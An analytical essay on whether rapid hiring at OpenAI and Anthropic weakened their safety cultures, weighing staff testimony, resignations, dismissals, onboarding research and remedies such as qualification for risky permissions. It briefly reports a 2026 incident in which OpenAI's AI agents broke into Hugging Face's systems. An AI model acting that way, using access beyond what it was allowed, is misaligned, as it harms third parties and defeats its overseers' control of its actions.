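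Anthropic and OpenAI have grown at a rare but not unprecedented pace, faster than Google and Facebook did at the same size but more slowly than Amazon or Uber. Google and Facebook are the closer comparisons, because Amazon was hiring large numbers of warehouse workers, who probably needed less time to learn their jobs than AI researchers do, and the Uber figure comes from one manager's description of the time he joined. Anthropic grew through the same headcount range as Google in well under three-quarters of the time. All six companies are famous successes, so the table can't show how often growth at these rates goes wrong.

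In the study of American start-ups, employee satisfaction peaked at a growth rate of 138%. Anthropic's rate is above that, and OpenAI's average is almost exactly 138%. The peak was based mostly on much smaller companies, and satisfaction varied little at growth rates near it, so the difference between the two labs' rates is little evidence of a difference in satisfaction.

Anthropic has hired very fast relative to its existing staff, but its sales have grown far faster. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) puts revenue at $6.6 million per employee, up from $1.4 million a year before. That is second only to the chipmaker Nvidia among the ten large media and technology firms in the comparison. If Anthropic's managers are overstretched, the number of customers may be as much the cause as the number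 of recruits, as the complaints about managers in the start-up study suggested.

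## Has fast hiring changed how AI labs work and treat safety?

An engineer who worked at OpenAI says fast hiring made its engineering untidier, but there is little evidence that it has changed how the company treats safety. The best-known safety disputes at OpenAI concern decisions by senior people, who were often under pressure from competitors. Most of the detailed testimony comes from former employees, and those who resign and publish their reasons are not a fair sample of the staff.

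### An engineer's year at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, the engineer whose recollections are the source for OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 headcounts, had founded a successful company before he joined in May 2024. He helped build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and left in June 2025. The staff had grown from just over 1,000 to more than 3,000 in a year, which put him in the top 30% by tenure. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* summarises the long blog post he published in July 2025.

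His headcounts and his rank fit the newcomer-share formula if the staff exactly tripled and 10% of the original thousand left, because veterans would then make up 0.9/3, or 30%, of the staff. OpenAI therefore closely matched the invented firm that tripled in a year. The rank is weak evidence about attrition, because if OpenAI had started with 1,200 people, a quarter of them would have had to leave to produce the same 30%. But the rank does make it unlikely that he exaggerated the growth, since 40% would have had to leave if OpenAI had started the year with 1,500 people.

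French-Owen wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly". Tangermann, in *OpenAI Engineer Quits, Says Company Is Pure Chaos Inside*, quotes his list of what breaks, which includes communication, reporting lines, shipping products, organising people and hiring. Nearly all the leaders were doing very different jobs from two or three years earlier. French-Owen saw about half a dozen libraries (packages of reusable code) for routine jobs such as managing queues, and three or four prototypes of Codex before the company settled on one. Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, quotes French-Owen's description of code that ranged from libraries Google veterans had designed for huge numbers of users to throwaway experiments by people fresh from their PhDs. OpenAI didn't enforce a style guide across the company.

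One would expect duplicates at a company where 70% of the staff are new, because a recruit who doesn't know that a queue library exists will write another. But French-Owen blames the way OpenAI makes decisions, in which whichever team does the work decides how to do it and no central committee plans the code. That would produce duplicates at a slow-growing company too. Size also matters, because nobody in a company of 3,000 knows what all the others are building. If OpenAI stopped hiring, its recruits would gradually learn what already existed and write fewer duplicates, but somebody would still have to merge the old ones. The competing prototypes may not have been wasteful, since the company couldn't know in advance which design would work best.

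He also admired much of what he saw. He thought his colleagues cared about doing the right thing. His team launched Codex in seven weeks, though he worked until 11 or midnight most nights and through most weekends. He was impressed that such a large company could still decide quickly and change direction at once.

French-Owen saw more safety work on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with making biological weapons, than on theoretical ones, such as AI systems that seek power. Newcomers may not be the reason for this emphasis. In May 2024, the month he joined, OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, its team for controlling future highly capable AI, almost as soon as the team's two leaders left, according to Lawfare.

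After only a year, French-Owen had been at OpenAI longer than 70% of his colleagues, but he wasn't there when it had 300 people and launched ChatGPT. He can describe working at the company while it was tripling in size, but he can't compare that with what it was like before.

### A safety lead's resignation

David Robinson saw much more of the change, having worked at OpenAI for three and a half years before he resigned in October 2026. He says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied its major launches. He also calls himself one of the company's longest-serving employees, and the headcounts support this. OpenAI had roughly 440 people when he arrived in about April 2023, assuming steady growth between that year's February and November counts. Even if all of them had stayed, they would be less than a tenth of the 4,500 employees in March 2026.

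Robinson explained his decision in an essay in *The Atlantic*, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes at length. He argues that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He says this guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the systems become more capable. His example is from 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

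He wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026) quotes him as saying that people need to look beyond new rules and laws to the culture of the companies. But he thinks stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside OpenAI.

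The first of his two remarks about hiring is that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience of keeping aircraft safe or running nuclear reactors without accidents. This is a complaint about whom OpenAI hired, and it could have chosen such people for some of the thousands of jobs it filled. James March's model of organisational learning suggests they would be valuable because they would hold beliefs that the company lacks. Growing more slowly wouldn't have brought them in unless OpenAI had also looked for them.

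Robinson also says that he and his colleagues were so busy sprinting that they seldom had time to consider big changes. Fast hiring could be partly responsible, because interviewing and training new people take up veterans' time. But The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says his complaint was about sprinting from launch to launch. If OpenAI had hired more slowly but kept the same launches, the veterans would have had fewer people to train but also fewer to share the work. Slower hiring might therefore have helped for a few months and then made things worse.

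Robinson says that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, and French-Owen was impressed that it had kept its start-up habits. Neither describes newcomers diluting the culture. If they are both right, OpenAI's norm of launching quickly and fixing things later survived a twelvefold increase in staff. Robinson objects partly to that survival, and a company can indeed have the wrong norms even if it succeeds in passing them on to thousands of recruits.

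OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He said OpenAI was improving the security of its test environments, training models to do tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and monitoring models more closely during training.

OpenAI had recently done some of what he described. The News International reports that the company cancelled its latest model because of safety problems found in testing, and stopped training its most advanced models. A company that didn't care about safety would be unlikely to make such expensive decisions. But they came after the Hugging Face incident, so they also fit Robinson's description of a company that improves its safeguards in response to failures.

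Robinson acknowledges hiring a public relations firm but says he alone decided to speak out. A week later, he repeated his criticism in an American public radio interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

### Three dismissals and a successful protest

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. The third person dismissed, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

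OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't link this to the incident or to their contact with METR. It hasn't disclosed the specifics. In AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company calls their conduct a "breach of trust".

In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three deny leaking concerns to the press about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and deny any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He says communicating with METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and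 that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished doing so.

According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three believe that these reasons were pretexts and that OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. They also worry that the company may retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denies both charges.

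Outsiders can't tell who is right without the details OpenAI has withheld, and the three have an interest in defending their reputations. But hiring speed plays little part in either version, whether the three broke OpenAI's rules or senior managers punished dissent. Only Wang's email access might reflect rapid growth. An IT department that sets up accounts for a dozen recruits a day could easily forget to close an old permission, though this also happens at slow-growing companies.

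The letter warns that such abrupt dismissals are "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". A report from the same month, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), suggests that this culture was still strong in the summer. It draws on internal messages to describe a dispute between staff and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the company. The dispute began on 1 June, when the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a forthcoming blog post about AI policy. Although most of the staff had joined within the previous two years, employees were still willing to challenge a founder openly, and Brockman backed down.

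OpenAI's reliance on Slack may have helped. French-Owen wrote that everything there runs on the workplace chat program, so a recruit in her first month can watch colleagues object to the president and see what happens to them. In Roberto Weber's coordination game, growing groups kept a high standard only if newcomers could see how the others had played. But recruits learn just as quickly from seeing a colleague punished. The protest began about four months before the dismissals, so it isn't evidence that employees are still as willing to speak up. It was also about policy, and arguing with the president over a blog post may feel safer than reporting a problem that would delay a launch.

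Fortune (2024) reported in August that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, saw a "chilling effect" on people there trying to publish research about the risks of AGI (AI that can do most of what people can). He said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what researchers could publish. Less than two years later, employees got the president to back down. Either this effect had faded, or it limited what staff could publish more than what they could say to one another.

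### Testimony from other labs

Jacob Coxon, one of the few critics who have worked at two AI labs, spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before leaving the industry in September 2026. LADbible reports that he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Anthropic's headcount has grown faster than OpenAI's since 2024, so if hiring speed were the main problem, we might expect him to find Anthropic worse. The quoted sentence doesn't rank the two companies, however, and one person's opinion is slight evidence.

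Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his letter to colleagues, which said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't explain why he was leaving. His remark implies that Anthropic was trying to follow its values, which is a milder criticism than Coxon's. It fits almost any explanation of why that was hard, such as new employees not knowing the values, or deadlines getting in the way for veteran employees who know them well.

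In the same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI because of its plans for advertising and the risk that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. Two of xAI's co-founders also left that month. Their departures are relevant to the loss of early staff, but Entrepreneur's report gives no sign that recruits contributed to them.

Google DeepMind would be an especially useful comparison because it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, but many of its staff already knew their employer well when Google formed the lab. If it took the same shortcuts under the same competition, newcomers would be an unlikely cause. But without a separate headcount for the lab, researchers couldn't link even excellent testimony from its staff to a growth rate.

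### Rival explanations

Commentators often mention growth together with other causes. Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Fortune (2024) in May that OpenAI's culture came from "super-hyper-growth" and from being the most important company in a historic trend. These are separate explanations, because a company can become that important with a small staff. The table lists five possible causes of a decline in safety culture and what we would expect to see if each were true.

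| Main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Hiring speed | More lapses among new staff and in the teams that grew fastest, easing some months after hiring slows |
| Commercial pressure | Safety work losing people and computing to products that make money, however long the staff have been there |
| Competition | Shortcuts whenever a rival is about to launch something, including at labs that hire slowly |
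| Leaders' decisions | Sudden changes after particular orders, and large differences between labs that hire equally fast |
| Loss of early staff | A decline after certain people leave, even in a year with no growth |

The clearest case from OpenAI's history points more to commercial pressure and leaders' decisions than to fast hiring. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that OpenAI had put products ahead of its safety culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). According to Lawfare, OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources, but Leike said the team had struggled to get enough for crucial research. Senior people made that promise, and only they, not new recruits, could have made sure that the team got the computing it needed.

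Competition seems to have driven a later change. Ten current and former employees told Criddle (2026, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*) that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the models behind ChatGPT. Criddle links the shift to competition from Google and Anthropic, and says it prompted senior staff to leave. On this account, three of the causes in the table acted in sequence: competition, a change in leaders' priorities, and the loss of experienced staff. Someone who looked only at the departures could blame them for a change that had already begun.

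But senior people aren't always veterans. In August 2026 several of OpenAI's top executives left within a month, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the changes mainly to strategy. Brockman wanted a team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. One of those who left, chief revenue officer Denise Dresser, had been in the job for only eight months, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, so by the one-year convention she was still a newcomer. A company that triples its staff also hires executives, who may not know which of its unwritten rules matter. Still, the two most powerful people at OpenAI, Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman, helped found it.

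The loss of early staff is the explanation hardest to separate from growth, because both reduce the share of employees who remember how things used to be. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023. If all of them had stayed, growth alone would have cut their share of the staff from 100% to 17% by March 2026. If half had left, their share would have fallen to about 9%, and growth would still account for most of the drop.

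Some employees influence a company more than others, though. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that OpenAI's success depended on a particular group of researchers, most of whom have left. Gwern also says that those who stayed saw managers hunt for leaks and threaten departing staff with the loss of their shares. If recruits learn mainly from respected senior colleagues, losing 20 of them could change the company more than hiring 2,000 other people. The study of early employees' deaths at start-ups supports this idea.

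Doubts about OpenAI's commitment to safety also predate most of its growth. In 2022, when the company had no more than about 300 employees, one of its researchers, Hilton, defended it in an online post called *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. One reader replied that the post, whatever its purpose, had much the same effect as safetywashing, which means making a company look more careful than it is. One forum comment doesn't establish that OpenAI's safety culture was poor in 2022, but anyone who says that hiring ruined the culture needs evidence that it was better before.

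The timing of the disputes doesn't settle the question. Leike resigned when OpenAI was growing at about 60% a year, which looks like its slowest growth since ChatGPT appeared, although that estimate is rough. The disputes of 2026 also came after growth had slowed, from about 200% a year to about 70%. Both facts seem to count against hiring speed as the cause. But the effects of fast hiring may take many months to appear, and each set of disputes followed a period of much faster growth. With only two clusters of disputes and a few uncertain headcounts, it is easy to find a delay that makes the timing fit the theory.

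The causes also overlap. Leaders decide how fast to hire, and they often hire fast because competitors do. The same decision may bring in 2,000 recruits, shorten the schedule for the next launch and lead a cautious veteran to leave. Fast hiring is therefore most plausibly a contributing cause. When something else has already put safety under pressure, fast hiring may leave fewer people who know how to handle a safety concern, or give them less time to do it. It may have played a similar part in Uber's scandals.

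### Evidence that could separate the causes

Independent assessments of the labs' safety offer limited evidence on whether fast hiring has affected it. If two labs had hired at similar rates but had very different safety records, hiring speed couldn't explain most of the difference. But only Anthropic and OpenAI have usable growth rates over several years, so even perfectly accurate safety scores would provide only two data points, and the two labs also differ in their leaders, products and age. Assessors also tend to judge a lab's models and published policies, which may be the work of a few hundred specialists. A lab could do well on those while norms weakened among the rest of its staff.

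Comparing teams within one company would be better, because they share leaders, competitors and a need for revenue. Suppose a lab regularly asks its staff whether they would report a safety problem that might delay a launch. The share who say yes falls from 80% to 61% in a team that has tripled in size, and from 80% to 75% in a team that hasn't grown. Company-wide changes could explain a fall of five percentage points in both teams, which leaves 14 points that might be due to growth.

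The lab could then separate the answers by tenure. If the larger team is 70% newcomers, its score of 61% could mean that 75% of veterans and 55% of newcomers would report the problem. In that case, the newcomers haven't learned the norm, and better onboarding might help. But if both groups score 61%, the veterans have changed too. They may have given up on reporting problems because so few colleagues would support them, or a manager may have punished somebody for doing it. Teaching newcomers the norm would then do little good until veterans felt safe following it again.

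The labs haven't published surveys of this kind, broken down by tenure and team. They also haven't published how many safety staff left each year, or how long the people who set up and supervised the agents in the 2026 incidents had worked there. Without knowing how long those people had worked there, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether inexperience played a part in the incidents.

Even good surveys would leave some doubt about the effect of fast hiring, because the teams that triple in size are probably the ones whose products are selling, and those teams also face the most pressure to launch. Employees who fear for their jobs may not answer their employer honestly. An outside organisation could collect the answers anonymously, but in a small safety team, a person's tenure and job might be enough to identify them.

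## What lets an organisation hire fast and keep its standards?

A company can guard against the effects of fast hiring without knowing whether hiring caused its past problems. The best-tested precautions are cheap ways to help recruits settle in. Measures that protect standards more directly, such as hiring more slowly or testing people before they work alone, cost much more and have less direct evidence to support them.

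### Structured onboarding

Talya Bauer and her colleagues have twice pooled the research on structured onboarding, which gives every recruit a timetable and a role model. Their first analysis, *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (2007), combined 70 samples of newcomers. Recruits with more structured onboarding tended to understand their roles better and feel more capable and accepted. Those who did tended to perform better and stay longer.

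Their 2025 update examines each part of onboarding separately. The table shows how strongly each part correlates with newcomers' adjustment, which covers how accepted they feel, how well they know their role and tasks and, in most rows, how well they think they fit. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| What the newcomer experiences | Correlation with adjustment |
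|---|---|
| Experienced role models who affirm who she is | 0.29 to 0.47 |
| A set sequence and timetable | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Mentoring and support from colleagues | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Training in groups, away from the job | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Undermining by colleagues | −0.39 to −0.50 |

A fast-growing company lacks role models, which have the strongest link with adjustment. Group training is the easiest part to expand, but its link with adjustment is the weakest. The figures for undermining come from only a few studies, but they suggest that assigning a recruit to an overworked veteran who resents her could be worse than assigning her to no one.

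These are correlations, and recruits with more initiative may be more likely to find mentors and also settle in faster. When Bauer and colleagues controlled for initiative and experience, the link between mentoring and settling in was weaker but still present. Settling in is only weakly linked to staying. Feeling accepted has a correlation of −0.12 with actually leaving, so it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in who leaves.

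Google tested a cheaper measure. On the Sunday before a recruit started, her manager received a checklist of five actions, such as discussing her role and responsibilities. Laszlo Bock, Google's former head of personnel, said this raised new hires' productivity by 25%, according to EduMe, a training company. The psychologist Adam Grant says in *The Surprising Value of Obvious Insights* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) that recruits got up to speed a month faster. If both figures describe the same gain, recruits took three months to get up to speed instead of about four.

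Trisca, writing for the software company Zavvy, describes the result differently, applying the 25% to recruits whose managers acted on the checklist. Managers who follow a checklist would probably have looked after their recruits anyway. Even if the checklist caused the whole gain, a company where half the managers ignored it would save an average of two weeks per recruit, not a month. A second trial partly avoids this problem. According to DevPath's *How Google Reduced Ramp-Up & Improved Productivity 25%*, Google sent a reminder to only some new hires, and those who got it asked for feedback more often and became productive sooner.

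A gain of this size would matter a great deal to a company that doubles every six months. In the example based on Will Larson's figures, such a company gets only 5% more work from twice as many people, because each recruit needs six months of training. If training took four and a half months, the company would get about 31% more. But Google measured how soon recruits became productive, and neither trial shows whether they also learned to check their work or report a colleague's mistake.

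### One course for every engineer

Facebook had about 15 engineers in January 2006 and more than doubled that number every year. In the summer of 2008, when the team was about to pass 150, it began sending every new engineer through a six-week course called Bootcamp. Andrew Bosworth, who ran the course, wrote that a few senior engineers took turns as mentors, reviewed all the recruits' code and held office hours for questions people might be too timid to ask elsewhere (Facebook, 2009). Recruits fixed real bugs from their first day and chose a permanent team only at the end.

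Senior hires also went through Facebook's bootcamp. In Stanford eCorner's *Hiring and Bootcamp at Facebook* (2013), Jocelyn Goldfein, a director of engineering, recalls that she came from a vice-president's job at another company and had not written code for seven years. Facebook gave her a laptop and five bugs to fix.

The course leaves the teaching to a few people who are good at it. The invented firm grows from 1,000 people to 3,000 in a year and keeps 2,100 recruits. If they arrive evenly, about 240 are on a six-week course at any time. With four recruits to a mentor, the firm needs about 60 mentors, or 7% of its 900 veterans. Everyone else can get on with their work, and the recruits all learn the same standards.

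They still have a lot to learn afterwards. *Large Scale Analysis of New Employee Network Dynamics* (2023) followed more than 10,000 people who joined Microsoft in early 2022 and found that, after six months, they still had significantly weaker networks of contacts than established employees. Bootcamp partly addressed this problem, because recruits who had trained together stayed in touch after joining different teams. Bosworth also thought that engineers who changed teams later carried the culture with them. He told Facebook (2012) that one advantage of a bigger staff was a larger supply of mentors.

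Bosworth says that the course greatly reduced the time other teams spent on recruits and kept standards consistent. He was describing his own programme, and Facebook had no similar group of engineers who skipped it to compare with. The course takes up more than a tenth of each recruit's first year. Because everyone learns the same habits, any bad habit it teaches spreads to the whole company.

### Hiring people who share the aims

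If recruits already share the organisation's aims, veterans have less to correct. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 for hiring such people. He compared a company of 100 people who are all very able and committed to its mission with a company of 1,000, of whom 200 are like that and 800 come at random from big technology firms. The second has twice as many excellent people, but Amodei preferred the first. He said people trust one another when everyone can see that their colleagues are able and dedicated. Without that trust, a company needs procedures and has to settle political disputes, which slow it down.

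This is a thought experiment, and choosing the 800 at random makes it an easy one. Research on newcomers gives his argument some support. In Bauer and colleagues' update, people who felt they fitted in were more satisfied with their jobs (a correlation of 0.46) and less inclined to leave (−0.31), but the link between fit and performance was not statistically significant. Feeling that you fit in is also different from passing an interview about the company's mission, which candidates can prepare for.

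Selecting for shared aims also takes up veterans' time. By Larson's figures, each hire requires 20 hours of interviewing. If half of the people who currently pass failed a further test of commitment, each hire would require 40 hours.

The bigger drawback is uniformity of opinion. In James March's model, an organisation that hires people who already agree with it loses its best chance of finding its own mistakes. Amodei said in the same interview that open-mindedness is the most important quality in a researcher, that it often comes from being new to a field, and that experience is often a disadvantage. A lab could try to hire people who share its aims but disagree about methods, but this is difficult at an AI lab because how much risk to accept is a question about both.

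### Slower hiring and limits on newcomers

The most direct remedy is to hire more slowly, or to hire in stages with a pause after each. The pause gives new recruits time to learn enough to teach the next group. In Roberto Weber's laboratory study, managers kept up their groups' standards only after learning to add people slowly, but this happened only twice.

A company can choose its pace by deciding how many newcomers each veteran can look after. If the limit is k newcomers per veteran and attrition is a, the highest growth rate that respects it is:

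g = k(1 − a) − a

With 10% attrition, an organisation can grow by up to 35% a year if it takes one newcomer for every two veterans, 80% if it takes one per veteran, and 170% if it takes two per veteran. If only a fifth of veterans are good at teaching and each of those can take three recruits, the organisation can take 0.6 newcomers per veteran and grow by up to 44% a year.

A limit set for each team works better than one for the whole company, because it stops managers from putting all the recruits in one place. But it also blocks hiring in the teams that need people most. Nobody seems to know what the limit should be. The nearest evidence, on the Border Patrol's overstretched supervisors, doesn't show what harm resulted.

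Anthropic is the clearest case of a frontier lab that deliberately slowed its hiring. Amodei said that the company grew from 300 people to 800 in the first seven or eight months of 2024, and to 900 or 950 in the next three. He saw a turning point at around 1,000 people and wanted to be much more careful from there. He asked not to be quoted on the exact numbers, but they imply that annualised growth fell from roughly 380% to between 60% and 100%. Even after slowing, Anthropic was growing faster than Facebook did on average between 2009 and 2013.

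The slowdown ended in 2025, when Anthropic was again growing by more than 150% a year. If it had grown at 80% a year from the end of 2024, it would have had about 2,600 employees in September 2026 instead of 5,300. Some of the new employees were also far from the veterans. Contrary Research reports that in September 2025 the company planned to triple its staff outside the United States and recruit in India, Japan, Korea, Australia and Europe.

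A pause of a few months may still have helped the 600 or so people who arrived in 2024. But the episode shows how hard it is to keep hiring slowly. Anthropic's sales were growing much faster than its staff, and holding staff growth to 80% would have meant serving its customers with half as many people while its rivals kept hiring.

### What leaders can do themselves

By February 2026 Anthropic had 2,500 employees, and Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on its culture. Every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for an hour, working from a three- or four-page document, and then takes questions. He also writes frequently on the company's chat system, often about worries staff have raised in internal surveys. He said this direct contact achieves something that messages passed through six levels of management can't, and that other AI companies had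 suffered more infighting as they grew.

Unlike mentoring, a speech takes an hour however many people listen. It also lets recruits hear how the chief executive answers an uncomfortable question. But a speech can't correct anyone's work. Amodei is also not a neutral judge of how cohesive his own company is, and his description may already be out of date, because at least 53% of the staff in September 2026 had joined since he gave that interview.

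Relying on a leader also ties the culture to that leader's decisions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* that, in the same month, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training its AI beyond a certain capability level unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. The company cited competition and a lack of regulation. Thousands of recruits who had learned the company's culture well wouldn't have prevented this, because the leadership changed the standard itself. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business.

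Anthropic has more formal safeguards, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the company's directors, and the law requires the company to weigh its public mission against shareholders' interests. These arrangements don't depend on what recruits have learned, but they give employees a small role through a class of shares that can vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Most of the staff have been there for less than two years, so most of the employees who could help overrule it are new.

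OpenAI, by contrast, planned to keep hiring fast throughout 2026, and when David Robinson criticised its culture, it replied with a list of mostly technical safeguards. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, surveys new employees after 30, 90 and 365 days. The sample statements in its guide are about having the right tools, feeling productive and feeling valued. Such a survey will more easily identify recruits who feel lost than those who are content but have picked up a bad habit.

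### Qualification before working alone

All these measures are meant to help recruits pick up good habits quickly. Where one mistake can do serious damage, an organisation can instead stop people from acting alone until they have proved they can do the job.

At American nuclear reactors, for example, operators need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, and must pass a written examination and a practical test to get it. The licence is valid only at a particular plant, since knowing one reactor isn't enough to run another. Trainees may handle the controls only under the direction and in the presence of a licensed operator. Once licensed, they must keep working regular shifts and passing tests.

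When an organisation hires too fast, a formal qualification requirement keeps unqualified recruits from doing the work. If a nuclear plant took on 40 trainees and could qualify only ten a year, it would waste a lot of money on people who were waiting, but no unqualified person would run the reactor. A company that relies on informal norms would put all 40 to work at once, and some of them would do the work badly.

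The test has to be independent of the people who need the staff, because they may drop it when too many recruits fail, as Washington's police academy did. It also has to measure ability and not just hours of study, because hours are easy to fake, as Zenefits found.

An AI lab could reserve a few permissions for qualified staff, such as starting a large training run, giving an AI agent access to the internet, or changing the filters that block dangerous requests. If 300 of its 5,000 employees needed those permissions, the rest of the company could grow without adding to the number of people who can make the worst mistakes. This would be close to what Robinson recommends. However, examiners would constantly have to rewrite the qualification test, because a lab's systems may change completely in a year. Nuclear plants mostly avoid this problem because a reactor changes little in ten years. Qualification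 also wouldn't restrain leaders who order something reckless.

Amodei talks about procedures as a burden a company takes on when its people don't fully trust one another, but reactor operators follow them even among colleagues they trust, because careful people also make mistakes. He is right that procedures can be a burden. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025) asked staff at a large German bakery chain which checklists took the most time for the least benefit. The chain then dropped two of them in a randomly chosen half of its shops. Sales rose and far fewer shop managers left, with no measurable increase in problems. The experiment removed only the checklists that staff thought least useful, so it supports having few controls and choosing them well.

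### AI systems in place of recruits

Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. If AI systems can do the work of new engineers, a lab might avoid many of the costs of fast hiring by hiring fewer people. AI systems could also take over some of the teaching, since a recruit can ask one why a piece of code exists without interrupting anyone. That would leave veterans more time for their own work, which made a large difference in the example based on Larson's figures.

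So far Anthropic has used AI systems alongside recruits. Its headcount was still growing at 175% a year while Claude was writing most of its code. It may well have hired fewer people than it would have without AI, since its revenue per employee rose almost fivefold in a year, but higher prices or a better product could also explain much of that rise. Many of its jobs, such as those in sales, don't involve writing code.

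The work that remains falls on the people who know the company's standards. If 100 veterans each spend ten hours a week reviewing code, and the staff writes 1,000 changes a week, they can spend an hour on each change. Now suppose AI systems write 90% of the changes.

| Changes written by people | Total changes a week | Veteran time for each |
|---|---|---|
| As many as before | 10,000 | 6 minutes |
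| A fifth as many | 2,000 | 30 minutes |

A second AI system could review every change first and send the veterans only the doubtful ones. If it sent them one change in ten, they would again have at least an hour for each. The company's standards would then depend on whether the system sent the right changes, and the veterans would have to check some of the rest to find out.

Recruits may also learn less. Bosworth wrote that most Bootcamp graduates thought the most valuable part was the real tasks they were given, largely fixing small faults. AI systems can now do many such tasks faster than a recruit. A manager who gives them all to an AI system gets more done this month, but in two years the company may have fewer people who can tell good work from bad. The company could keep some of these tasks for recruits and accept that they will take longer.

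This problem will grow if the labs' plans succeed. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems improve their own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. A few veterans would then supervise far more work than any group of recruits could produce. Unlike managers of people, they could give a written standard to every copy of an AI system at once. Amodei said in the February interview that Anthropic's models behave more consistently when they learn general principles than when they get a list of rules. But somebody has to write those principles down first, and much of what veterans know about working safely may never have been written down.
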